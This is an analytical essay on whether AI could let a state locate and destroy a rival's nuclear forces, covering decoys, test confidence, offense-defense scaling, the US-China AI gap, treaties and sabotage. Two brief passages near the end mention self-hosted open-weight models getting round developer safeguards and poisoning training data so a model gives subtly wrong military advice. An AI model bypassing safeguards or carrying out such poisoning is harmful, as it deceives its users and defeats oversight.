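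How long the rule lasts matters as much as how risky it is. It would add a risk of about 0.2 per cent if used for two years, until decoys or patches enter service, and about 3 per cent if left in place for 30 years. A defender that uses the rule to cover a short gap can reasonably claim to have kept pace. If it relies on the rule indefinitely, it keeps its ability to retaliate by accepting a permanent danger that better-hidden weapons would have avoided.

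Dispersal and more submarine patrols are safer in this respect because they let leaders wait, but they also carry accident risks and can alarm a rival in a crisis. A state that depends on silos has fewer ways to give its leaders time. The attacker is also at risk, because a mistaken launch would probably hit its cities. If a rival adopts launch on warning in response to the attacker's better weapons, the attacker may end up less safe than before it built them.

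## Whether each side knows what it must beat

A government won't disperse its launchers or change its launch rules in response to a danger it hasn't noticed. Premise 4 is that the defender learns in time what it must counter. Whether it does depends on what the attacker has gained and how much of that the defender can see. The attacker faces uncertainty too, since it can't be sure it has found all the defender's weapons.

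### Visible and hidden gains

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that when AI helps an attacker make physical changes, such as filling the sea with sensors or building a national missile defence, rivals can see the evidence and probably have time to respond. Better analysis of the images and signals an attacker already collects may leave no evidence, so rivals might not know that a breakthrough had occurred, and the window of vulnerability could be larger.

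A defender can see most of the systems in Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike, but it may not see improvements to them. It can count radar satellites that a rival launched for conventional war, but it can't see when new software lets them follow missile launchers. Bracken contrasts this with the Cold War, when satellites could count missiles, though with difficulty. A picture of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Spies and hackers can find out something, as the Soviet Union's spy ring in the US Navy did about submarine tracking, but no government can count on having such a source.

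Attackers also choose what to hide. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, while a technique that exploits a flaw may stop working altogether. They advise concealing a capability that is unique and cheap to counter. East German intelligence sources described an American programme of this kind from the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING, which was meant to interfere with Soviet command networks. The United States gave no hint of it, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. A state has less reason for secrecy if it doubts that its rival can respond, according to Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*

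If attackers mostly hide gains that are cheap to counter, a defender will have trouble responding in time, but the gains it is least likely to hear about will often be ones it could defeat cheaply. Some inexpensive precautions may therefore work even if the defender never learns which gains they defeated.

Secrecy has a drawback for the attacker too, because a capability that nobody knows about can't frighten a rival into concessions. The rival may not believe an announcement without proof, but proof lets it start on a countermeasure. The attacker can get around this, at least for a while, by revealing that the capability works while giving false information about how. The rival then knows it is exposed but not what to fix. The United States apparently did this to the Soviet Union with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them.

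### Precautions before a breakthrough

A defender can assume the attacker has made a breakthrough and act before it has any evidence. Suppose it changes its launchers' routes and radio habits every two years, and each change defeats the attacker's current software. A hidden breakthrough lasts two years at most, even if the defender never discovers it. If the attacker needs six months to adapt its software, the defender is still exposed three-quarters of the time. Changing every year cuts the exposure to half the time, and changing every six months eliminates it. Crews could plausibly change their habits that often, but a defender couldn't replace its vehicles or rebuild hundreds of decoys twice a year. Some detectable features, such as a launcher's size and weight, would stay the same.

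The American plan for the MX missile shows what a more complete precaution would require. In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 of these missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 23 shelters and 22 decoys, and a large truck would move the missile and decoys between shelters. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), listed ten kinds of physical signal that might reveal the real missile, including heat, magnetism, chemical vapours and the slight tilt of the ground under its weight. The designers couldn't know which of these the Soviet Union would learn to detect, so they had to hide or imitate all of them. OTA called this "the equivalent of a new technology" and warned that doubts might remain even after testing.

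Those doubts mattered because the missiles' survival depended heavily on keeping their locations secret. By OTA's assumptions, 2,700 Soviet warheads aimed at the shelters would have destroyed about half the missiles. If the Soviet Union had found out which shelters held them, 200 warheads would have destroyed about 170. But OTA thought Soviet leaders would have taken a considerable risk by relying on such a discovery to attack.

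Buying the system and running it for ten years would have cost $43.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Keeping 100 missiles safe from the number of Soviet warheads OTA considered possible by 1990 would have raised the cost to $62 billion, and for the number possible by 1995, to $83 billion. The government would also have had to choose a faster building rate by 1983, or 1984 at the latest, without a reliable estimate of the Soviet force in 1990. It never built the shelters, and by 1983 the Reagan administration was proposing to put 100 MX missiles in existing silos instead.

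AI could make some of this cheaper now, particularly checking decoys against many kinds of sensor. It would do less to reduce the cost of thousands of shelters, and it wouldn't settle how large a threat the government should prepare for.

### How precautions feed an arms race

Some precautions, such as sending a launcher down a different road, give a rival little to fear. But Bracken thinks countries will most likely respond to better tracking by building more nuclear missiles, and a rival can't easily tell whether those are for retaliation or for a first strike. In 2019, American intelligence forecast that China would double its arsenal within a decade. Bracken suggests this may reflect Chinese concern about AI-directed searches, which is possible, though China had other reasons to build more weapons.

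The MX is an example of how worst-case planning can spread. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. Bunn and Tsipis explain that American planners, unsure how well it performed, cautiously made assumptions that favoured the attacker. This is sensible when designing a defence, but it also hid how uncertain the outcome of an attack would look to Soviet planners. The resulting fear became the main justification for new American weapons, including the MX and the Trident II submarine missile. The MX threatened Soviet silos, so American worry about the US second strike ended up weakening the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

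Something similar could happen before anyone has built an AI-designed tracking network. Pimpale argues that governments that merely believe AI will weaken their deterrents have reason to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning. Horowitz also treats beliefs about AI progress as affecting the nuclear risks states will take, separately from the progress itself. A rival can exploit such beliefs. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to provoke competitors into spending money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

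Winter-Levy adds that countermeasures can increase distrust and cause accidents. Launchers that drive faster to avoid tracking are more likely to crash, and crews that use their radios less are harder to control. Defenders therefore do best with precautions that they can repeat cheaply and that add no weapons, such as new routes, different radio habits and better decoys. Governments will take even these precautions only if they see the danger, and Bracken thinks Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to appreciate how seriously improved tracking threatens their small forces.

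### What an attacker can test

An attacker can test part of its tracking system in peacetime. It can predict where a launcher will be and then check the prediction against a separate source, such as an agent's report. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if n independent checks produce no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below

3 ÷ n.

An attacker facing 100 weapons must miss no more than about one in a thousand. To show that its tracking is that good, it would need 3,000 checks without a miss, equivalent to checking each launcher once a month for two and a half years.

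This test is demanding, but a patient attacker might pass it. However, the test covers only launchers the attacker already knows about, behaving as they do in peacetime. To estimate how many it has missed, the attacker can compare two sources, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose one source finds 90 launchers, another finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The second source has found 80 per cent of the launchers on the first list. If the two sources are independent, the second has probably found 80 per cent of all launchers, which makes the total 100. The two lists together contain 98, so about two launchers are on neither list.

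But if another 20 launchers are in tunnels that neither source covers, the lists do not change, and the attacker still estimates a total of 100 when there are 120. More data from the same two sources would make the attacker more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

The strike itself is even harder to test. Bunn and Tsipis report that a new American missile typically had 25 to 30 flight tests early in its deployment, then five to ten a year. The warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest weather in the world. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, although many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. No test had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, or shown how the first explosions would affect the warheads arriving after them. The Soviet attack expected to destroy 72 per cent of American silos would have destroyed only 45 per cent if all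 these uncertainties had reduced its effectiveness.

Computer models and missiles have improved since 1983, and AI could improve the models further. But a model of an event that has never happened still relies on tests of the event's parts. A real strike would also depend on several hundred people doing their jobs on time, which no simulation can guarantee.

### Telling a president that every weapon has been found

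Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She questions whether such certainty is possible, because it would require being certain that the system had seen through every countermeasure. Even if it were possible, the president might not believe the claim, or might believe it and still not act. As Winter-Levy says, acting would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons on the strength of that belief.

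Suppose the system reports a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything, but the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has deceived it. The president's estimate of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. If better AI raises the reported figure to 99.9 per cent, the president's estimate rises only to about 90 per cent. To raise it further, the president needs evidence about whether China has deceived the system, perhaps from a well-placed agent, which a more precise report from the same system doesn't provide.

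President Kennedy faced a simpler version of this choice on 21 October 1962, when he met his advisers to discuss an air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), they expected the strike to destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. They had located about 30, but estimated from the number of voyages by a Soviet ship that about 48 had arrived. The strike would therefore have destroyed about 27 and left 21, though only 8 to 12 of the missiles in Cuba were thought to be ready for use.

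McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, gave a different account of the meeting. McCone, the director of the CIA, had been in the room for much of the discussion. He wrote that a strike could not give "absolute assurance" of destroying every missile, and that the advisers "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A reader could easily take this to mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If each of the 30 known missiles had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 30 was only about 4 per cent. A president reading the output of an AI system could similarly mistake what a percentage refers to.

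Kennedy kept the strike ready but began with a naval blockade. Doubt about the missiles was one argument against attacking. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, also said a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor and could lead to general nuclear war.

Six days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an attack, relying on a CIA estimate that the nuclear warheads had not yet reached Cuba. Time reports that 162 were already there and that the Americans did not find out for 30 years. The CIA's estimate made an attack look safer than it was.

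Experts can also disagree about the count itself. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, studied a limited first strike on the few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union then had. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) describes a meeting that September at which General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and missiles, doubted the latest estimate of only about 20 Soviet launch pads. Two other generals disagreed with him. Power recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, but only once the United States had located the key targets.

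Secrecy would make an AI system's estimate harder to check. Green and Long report that so few officials know about some secret programmes that war game participants have to trust that the programmes work. One American who ran such games called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". If a president first heard of a tracking breakthrough during a crisis, very few advisers might understand it well enough to object.

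### Better estimates and more confident errors

AI could correct some of these mistakes. It could look for contradictions between sources, test its predictions against reports that were not used to make them, and work out what the data would look like if the rival were using a particular deception. A well-designed system would also label its figure as covering only known missiles.

Geist and Blumenthal argue that any method of combining sensor data depends on the assumptions built into it, and that wrong assumptions will mislead even a "superintelligent AI". They add that some current methods may give wrong answers even with good data. This objection is much stronger for deceptions the defender saves for wartime than for those it uses every day, because the attacker can study everyday deceptions, check its results and correct its assumptions, but has no examples of the saved ones to learn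 from. The defender is also better able to prepare such a deception because it can study its own forces freely.

The attacker's staff may not be able to spot such an error either. Corn, in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, warns that AI systems can be opaque and unpredictable, and that people may struggle to keep up with the information these systems produce. Users would also trust a system that had found conventional targets correctly for years. Better AI would therefore probably make the attacker's estimates more accurate on average, but the remaining errors harder for a leader to doubt.

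### A doubting attacker and an unaware defender

If an attacker can track every enemy weapon perfectly but its leaders don't trust the system enough to act, deterrence holds even though the defender has no countermeasure. A defender that doesn't know it is fully tracked won't start work on a countermeasure, however good its AI is, and will stay exposed until something prompts it to change.

Both could be true of the same two states at once. The attacker's doubts would then be keeping the defender safe without the defender knowing it. Those doubts might fade, since the attacker would have its 3,000 flawless results after two and a half years of monthly checks, and the defender would have done nothing in that time.

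Routine precautions can help even when they fail to hide anything. If the defender changed its launchers' operating patterns every six months, the attacker would complete at most 600 checks before its evidence went out of date. Even if its tracking were perfect, those checks could show only that it misses fewer than one launcher in 200. At that rate, the chance of finding all 100 launchers could be as low as 61 per cent.

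Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for satellites, interceptors and sensors in the sea, but unreliable for better analysis of existing data. A defender that doesn't know what it must beat can still be protected by the attacker's uncertainty, as long as the attacker's leaders insist on near certainty before striking. They may not insist on it in a severe crisis, because a leader who expects to be attacked anyway would compare a 61 per cent chance of finding every launcher with the losses from waiting.

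## What changes when one side has better AI

A defender that has noticed the danger still has to counter it, perhaps with worse AI than the attacker's. Premise 5 is that the defender's AI is about as good. Even if that is true, one side may benefit more than the other when both can search for ten times as many software flaws, analyse ten times as many images and build ten times as many decoys.

### When both sides can do more

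Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined how a contest changes when both sides' investment grows in the same proportion. They treat better AI as growth in investment, because a tool that finds software flaws ten times faster does the work of ten times as many people. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

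For example, an invader can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth far more than twice as much. France never extended the Maginot Line, its fortifications facing Germany, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army came through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

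In their software model, a system has N undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If the two searches are independent, it has on average

A × (1 − D ÷ N)

usable flaws. For a system with ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
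|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

As both sides find more flaws, the attacker benefits until each finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions but isn't in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, is less encouraging for a nuclear command network. An intruder who needs only one flaw still has a 90 per cent chance of having one when the defender has found nine out of ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively in the long run if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones, but they consider the short-term effect unclear.

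Automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do. If both sides run similar models, the defender could then find and fix most of the flaws the attacker will discover. Equal AI could therefore protect a defender in a way the table leaves out. A defender with weaker AI loses this protection, because the attacker's model may find flaws that the defender's can't.

Missile defence is probably an exception to the pattern. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping one missile. If 100 missiles meet 100 interceptors, about 50 get through, and if 1,000 meet 1,000, about 500 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose example is a warship under attack, doubt that any number of interceptors could stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. So growth in both missiles and interceptors keeps helping the side that fires the missiles.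 In a nuclear retaliation, that side is the defender, provided enough of its missiles have survived.

### Whether hiding follows the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply their model to hidden nuclear weapons, so what follows extends their reasoning. In their cases, the defender has to cover every gap and the attacker needs only one. A disarming strike reverses these roles, because the attacker's sensors have to cover every hiding place while the defender needs only a few gaps. Growth should then help the defender first and the attacker later.

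Suppose a defender has 25 launchers hidden at random and the attacker's sensors cover a quarter of the country. About 19 launchers escape detection. If the defender doubles its launchers and the attacker doubles its sensor coverage, 25 of the 50 launchers escape. If both double again, the sensors cover the whole country and none of the 100 launchers escapes. Sensors can cover all of a small country much sooner than all of a large one. North Korea has an area of about 120,000 square kilometres and Russia about 17 million, and the oceans are larger still.

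Decoys have no such ceiling. Suppose the sensors cover everything, the defender has 100 launchers among 900 perfect decoys, and the attacker has 500 warheads. The attacker can hit only half the targets, so 50 launchers survive. If the numbers of launchers, decoys and warheads all grow tenfold, 500 launchers survive. In practice, roads, crews and money limit the number of decoys, though a warhead costs far more than a decoy. The assumption that the decoys are perfect matters more. If the attacker's software mistakes only 1 per cent of the 9,000 decoys for launchers, they add just 90 targets, and 5,000 warheads are more than enough to hit every launcher.

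Equal growth therefore helps the defender on land only while its decoys still fool the software, or while its launchers have cover that sensors can't see through. The model also covers only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but have not explored this in depth.

### A leader that replies faster

The argument that an AI lead could be decisive depends on those further rounds of countermeasure and reply. Pimpale concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation, and that deterrence has lasted because it is hard to break. But the attacker prepares its reply while the defender is still working on a countermeasure, and better AI lets the attacker finish each reply sooner. The lead may also widen, since a state with stronger AI can use it to develop the next model, and each round would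 then leave the defender further behind.

Pimpale estimates that a side with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to gain a disarming capability. His scenario runs from 2032 to 2038 and assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. He deliberately doesn't specify how large a lead would be sufficient, so a government couldn't tell from his estimate when the two to five years had begun. The lower figure also fits badly with his view that missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable, because he allows three to five years to build it. Two years would be enough only if the attacker had started building before it had the lead, or could manage with far fewer interceptors.

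The earlier example of submarine-finding software against new patrol routes and an acoustic decoy can illustrate the effect of having better AI. As before, the table assumes that AI makes design ten times faster, that the attacker notices each fix immediately, and that new software can always defeat the fix.

| Who has the AI | Defender exposed in each round | Defender protected in each round | Share of time exposed |
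|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 44% |
| Both sides | about 2 years | 0.5 years | 80% |
| Attacker only | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 83% |
| Defender only | about 2 years | 3.2 years | 39% |

Faster iteration hurts the defender badly, as Pimpale argues, but the attacker's lead in AI causes very little of the harm. The defender is exposed 80 per cent of the time even when its AI is as good as the attacker's, because it spends most of each round noticing the problem and installing the fix.

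When the attacker has to build hardware, a lead in AI may not open a window. In the earlier example of radar satellites against decoys, an attacker with AI has its satellites in service in year 4.4. If a defender without AI learns of the project in year 0.4, when the design is complete, its decoys are ready in year 3.4, a year before the satellites. But this assumes that AI doesn't shorten building time. If AI halved the attacker's building time, the satellites would enter service in year 2.4, a year before the decoys.

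The attacker's lead in AI delays the defender most when the countermeasure needs a lot of design work. In the same set of examples, the new submarine class arrives 4.5 years later without AI than with it.

### How long a cheap countermeasure lasts

These examples support Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply in the 80,000 Hours interview. Lalwani points out that a defender can hang netting over roads or build decoys, and Winter-Levy adds that it can make its launchers drive faster. Neither thinks these measures require frontier AI. Such fixes take little design work, so they are almost as effective when the defender's AI is weak.

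But a cheap fix also has to keep working, and Lalwani accepts that the attacker can innovate too. The disagreement with Pimpale is therefore about how many rounds the contest runs and how many of them a cheap measure survives. Suppose the defender keeps ten small changes ready and introduces one each time the attacker defeats the last. If the attacker needs six months to rewrite its software each time, the ten changes last five years. If a measure instead forces the attacker to design and build new sensors, which takes 4.4 years, two such measures last almost nine years.

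Measures that remove a signal, such as tunnels, deep water or landlines used in place of radios, are the most likely to stay effective. Attackers can sometimes defeat imitations, such as decoys or false radio traffic, with software alone. Simple equipment also stays effective. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe that nuclear missiles can run on technology familiar in the 1950s and that the weapons are not networked, so hackers can't attack them directly. They add that the systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed.

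A defender can also use several cheap measures at once. If five measures each have an even chance of surviving the attacker's next improvement, and any one would be enough, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one still works. This assumes the five fail independently, but an informer who reveals where the launchers are could defeat them all together.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a last resort that no interceptor could stop. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the threat of climate damage would deter everyone. They call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous. Pimpale considers a related threat based on fallout and thinks it might deter a leader. But most fallout would land near the explosion, so the state making the threat would suffer far more than its enemy. Its own citizens and neutral countries would probably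 oppose the threat, and an attacker could try to destroy the weapons first.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The United States led China in AI by several months on public tests in mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

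Then, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. One index ranked it third in the world, slightly behind the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026). In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of 6 to 12 months that had reassured American officials might have disappeared.

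Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking, where Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Evidently, a state whose AI is close behind in general can still be far behind in hacking, a skill that threatens command networks.

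Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because they use different methods. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it overstates the gap, while comparing it with the next one below understates it. Comparing trend lines avoids this problem but can hide a sudden jump. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. RANE notes that the ranking of Kimi K3 excluded Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, so a government with access to such a model could have a larger lead than the rankings suggest. None of these tests measures skill at designing radars or decoys, and newer models may have changed the gap since July.

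The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If the speed-up from AI in design work doubles every year, the leader's engineers work 1.5 times as fast as the laggard's. If AI began to improve itself and the speed-up doubled every two months, the same lead would make them 11 times as fast.

How much an AI lead matters also depends on what the attacker has to build. Suppose the leader uses AI to design an interceptor, then spends three years producing it. A rival that stays seven months behind would have AI as good as the model that designed the interceptor for almost two and a half of those years. But if the new capability is software that takes ten weeks to install, the leader would have it in use for more than four months before the rival had AI as good as the model that wrote it.

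### What openly available models offer

A state without its own AI industry can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3 in late July, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) describes it as probably both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model.

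If a military runs an AI model on its own computers, no foreign company can cut off its access or see what its engineers ask. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, so a developer's rules against weapons work may not stop them.

Pimpale nevertheless expects Russia to rely on open models that are several years behind. The average gap of four months makes that look pessimistic for now, but a state needs more than a published model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than one chip can hold, so running thousands of copies takes many advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Companies could also stop publishing their best models once governments treat them as military secrets. Pimpale describes how a rival could corrupt training data so that a model gives subtly wrong advice on a narrow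 military subject, which a state using the model might never notice.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that AI will eventually overcome many nuclear deterrents, but that the United States probably could not overcome China's, even if it reached human-level AI first. Because China has its own AI industry, it could make an American first strike too uncertain to attempt, use the time this gained to improve its forces, and repeat this until innovation slowed.

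That is more persuasive about China's pace than about its starting point. CSIS estimated that at most 22 of China's mobile launchers would survive an American strike in 2035, even on high alert. China could match every American improvement from now on and still have only a small second strike, unless it also catches up.

China could also take the lead. Pimpale is unsure which country will be ahead, but thinks slower AI progress would favour China, which has more industrial capacity to build chips and power data centres. If China led, the United States would be the defender, and its quiet submarines in the open ocean would make it a strong one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that China has only about 600 warheads, far too few to bombard large areas of sea in the hope of hitting submarines whose positions it knows only roughly.

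Russia has the opposite problem, a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that AI-driven economies will outgrow Russia until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. This could happen even if no one could disarm Russia, so it isn't evidence that Russian countermeasures would fail. Wealth alone also doesn't give much leverage over a nuclear state. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence on the issues Moscow cares about most.

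The remaining nuclear states are Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. According to the essay, they are the most exposed, because they have fewer warheads for an attacker to find or intercept and most depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food. Sensors also have less ground to cover in small countries. These states can field cheap countermeasures, but a force with few launchers has no margin for one to fail.

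Allies can offset some of this weakness. Pimpale notes that an attacker might have to disarm every nuclear member of an alliance at once, though he is unsure that allies would retaliate for one another. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each of three allies, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of disarming all three. Britain and France have such an alliance with the United States, and North Korea has mutual-defence treaties with China and Russia. India and Israel have no such treaty with any nuclear power.

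### Negotiating limits

A defender that can't build a countermeasure might negotiate a treaty instead. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. A cap on interceptors looks the most promising, because other states can count interceptors, unlike improvements in software, and because fewer interceptors would let more of the surviving missiles through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences in this way for three decades.

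Persuading the leader to sign a treaty would be hard. Pimpale argues that arms control has worked only where both sides faced similar burdens, and that a leader has no reason to join a treaty that helps only its rival. The leader would also bargain based on the strength it expected to have later. In his longer essay, he warns that the terms could look shockingly harsh while the gap was still small, and that they would get worse every year the laggard waited. The laggard might have to offer minerals, market access or its claims in space.

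This probably understates what a laggard can offer. If it has adopted launch on warning because it fears a first strike, a false alarm could lead it to destroy the leader's cities. The leader gains some safety if the laggard drops that rule in exchange for the leader fielding fewer interceptors. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly calls on nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. It also proposes regular reports and independent audits of how their militaries use AI in nuclear operations.

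A leader that kept gaining strength might still break the agreement. Pimpale proposes that the leader deposit something valuable, such as its previous generation of missile designs or the parameters of an AI model, which the laggard would receive if the leader cheated. The deposit would need regular updates, because old designs lose value as the leader's defences improve.

Checking compliance would also be hard, since better AI would help the leader hide violations. Pimpale suggests AI inspectors whose memories are erased after they examine secret sites. The laggard would have to trust that the leader had not tampered with these inspectors, so he expects that human inspectors will still be needed at first.

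### Slowing the leader's AI

The side with worse AI could instead try to stop the gap from growing. According to a Perry World House summary, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a balance they call "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which great powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on the training of new models to strikes on data centres.

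Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together might delay a leader by several months. That delay could nearly close a seven-month lead but would make little difference to a three-year lead. Stealing the leader's methods or models could help more, because it advances the laggard's own AI. Sabotage and theft conflict, however, because a spy may lose access if the leader detects the sabotage.

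Restricting a rival's access to chips works for now, but mostly for the United States, which already limits sales to China. Pimpale expects both countries to make their own chips by about 2030. China could disrupt American supplies by attacking Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, but that would risk a major war.

Strikes on data centres would be even more dangerous. Warning systems can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, and many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so a conventional attack on them could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders. Even a successful strike would mainly prevent the training of new models. The side with better AI could keep running its existing models on far fewer computers, and the strike wouldn't affect any weapons it had already designed. A government considering a strike would therefore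 have to act before it could see satellites or interceptors being built, and before it knew whether the lead would last.
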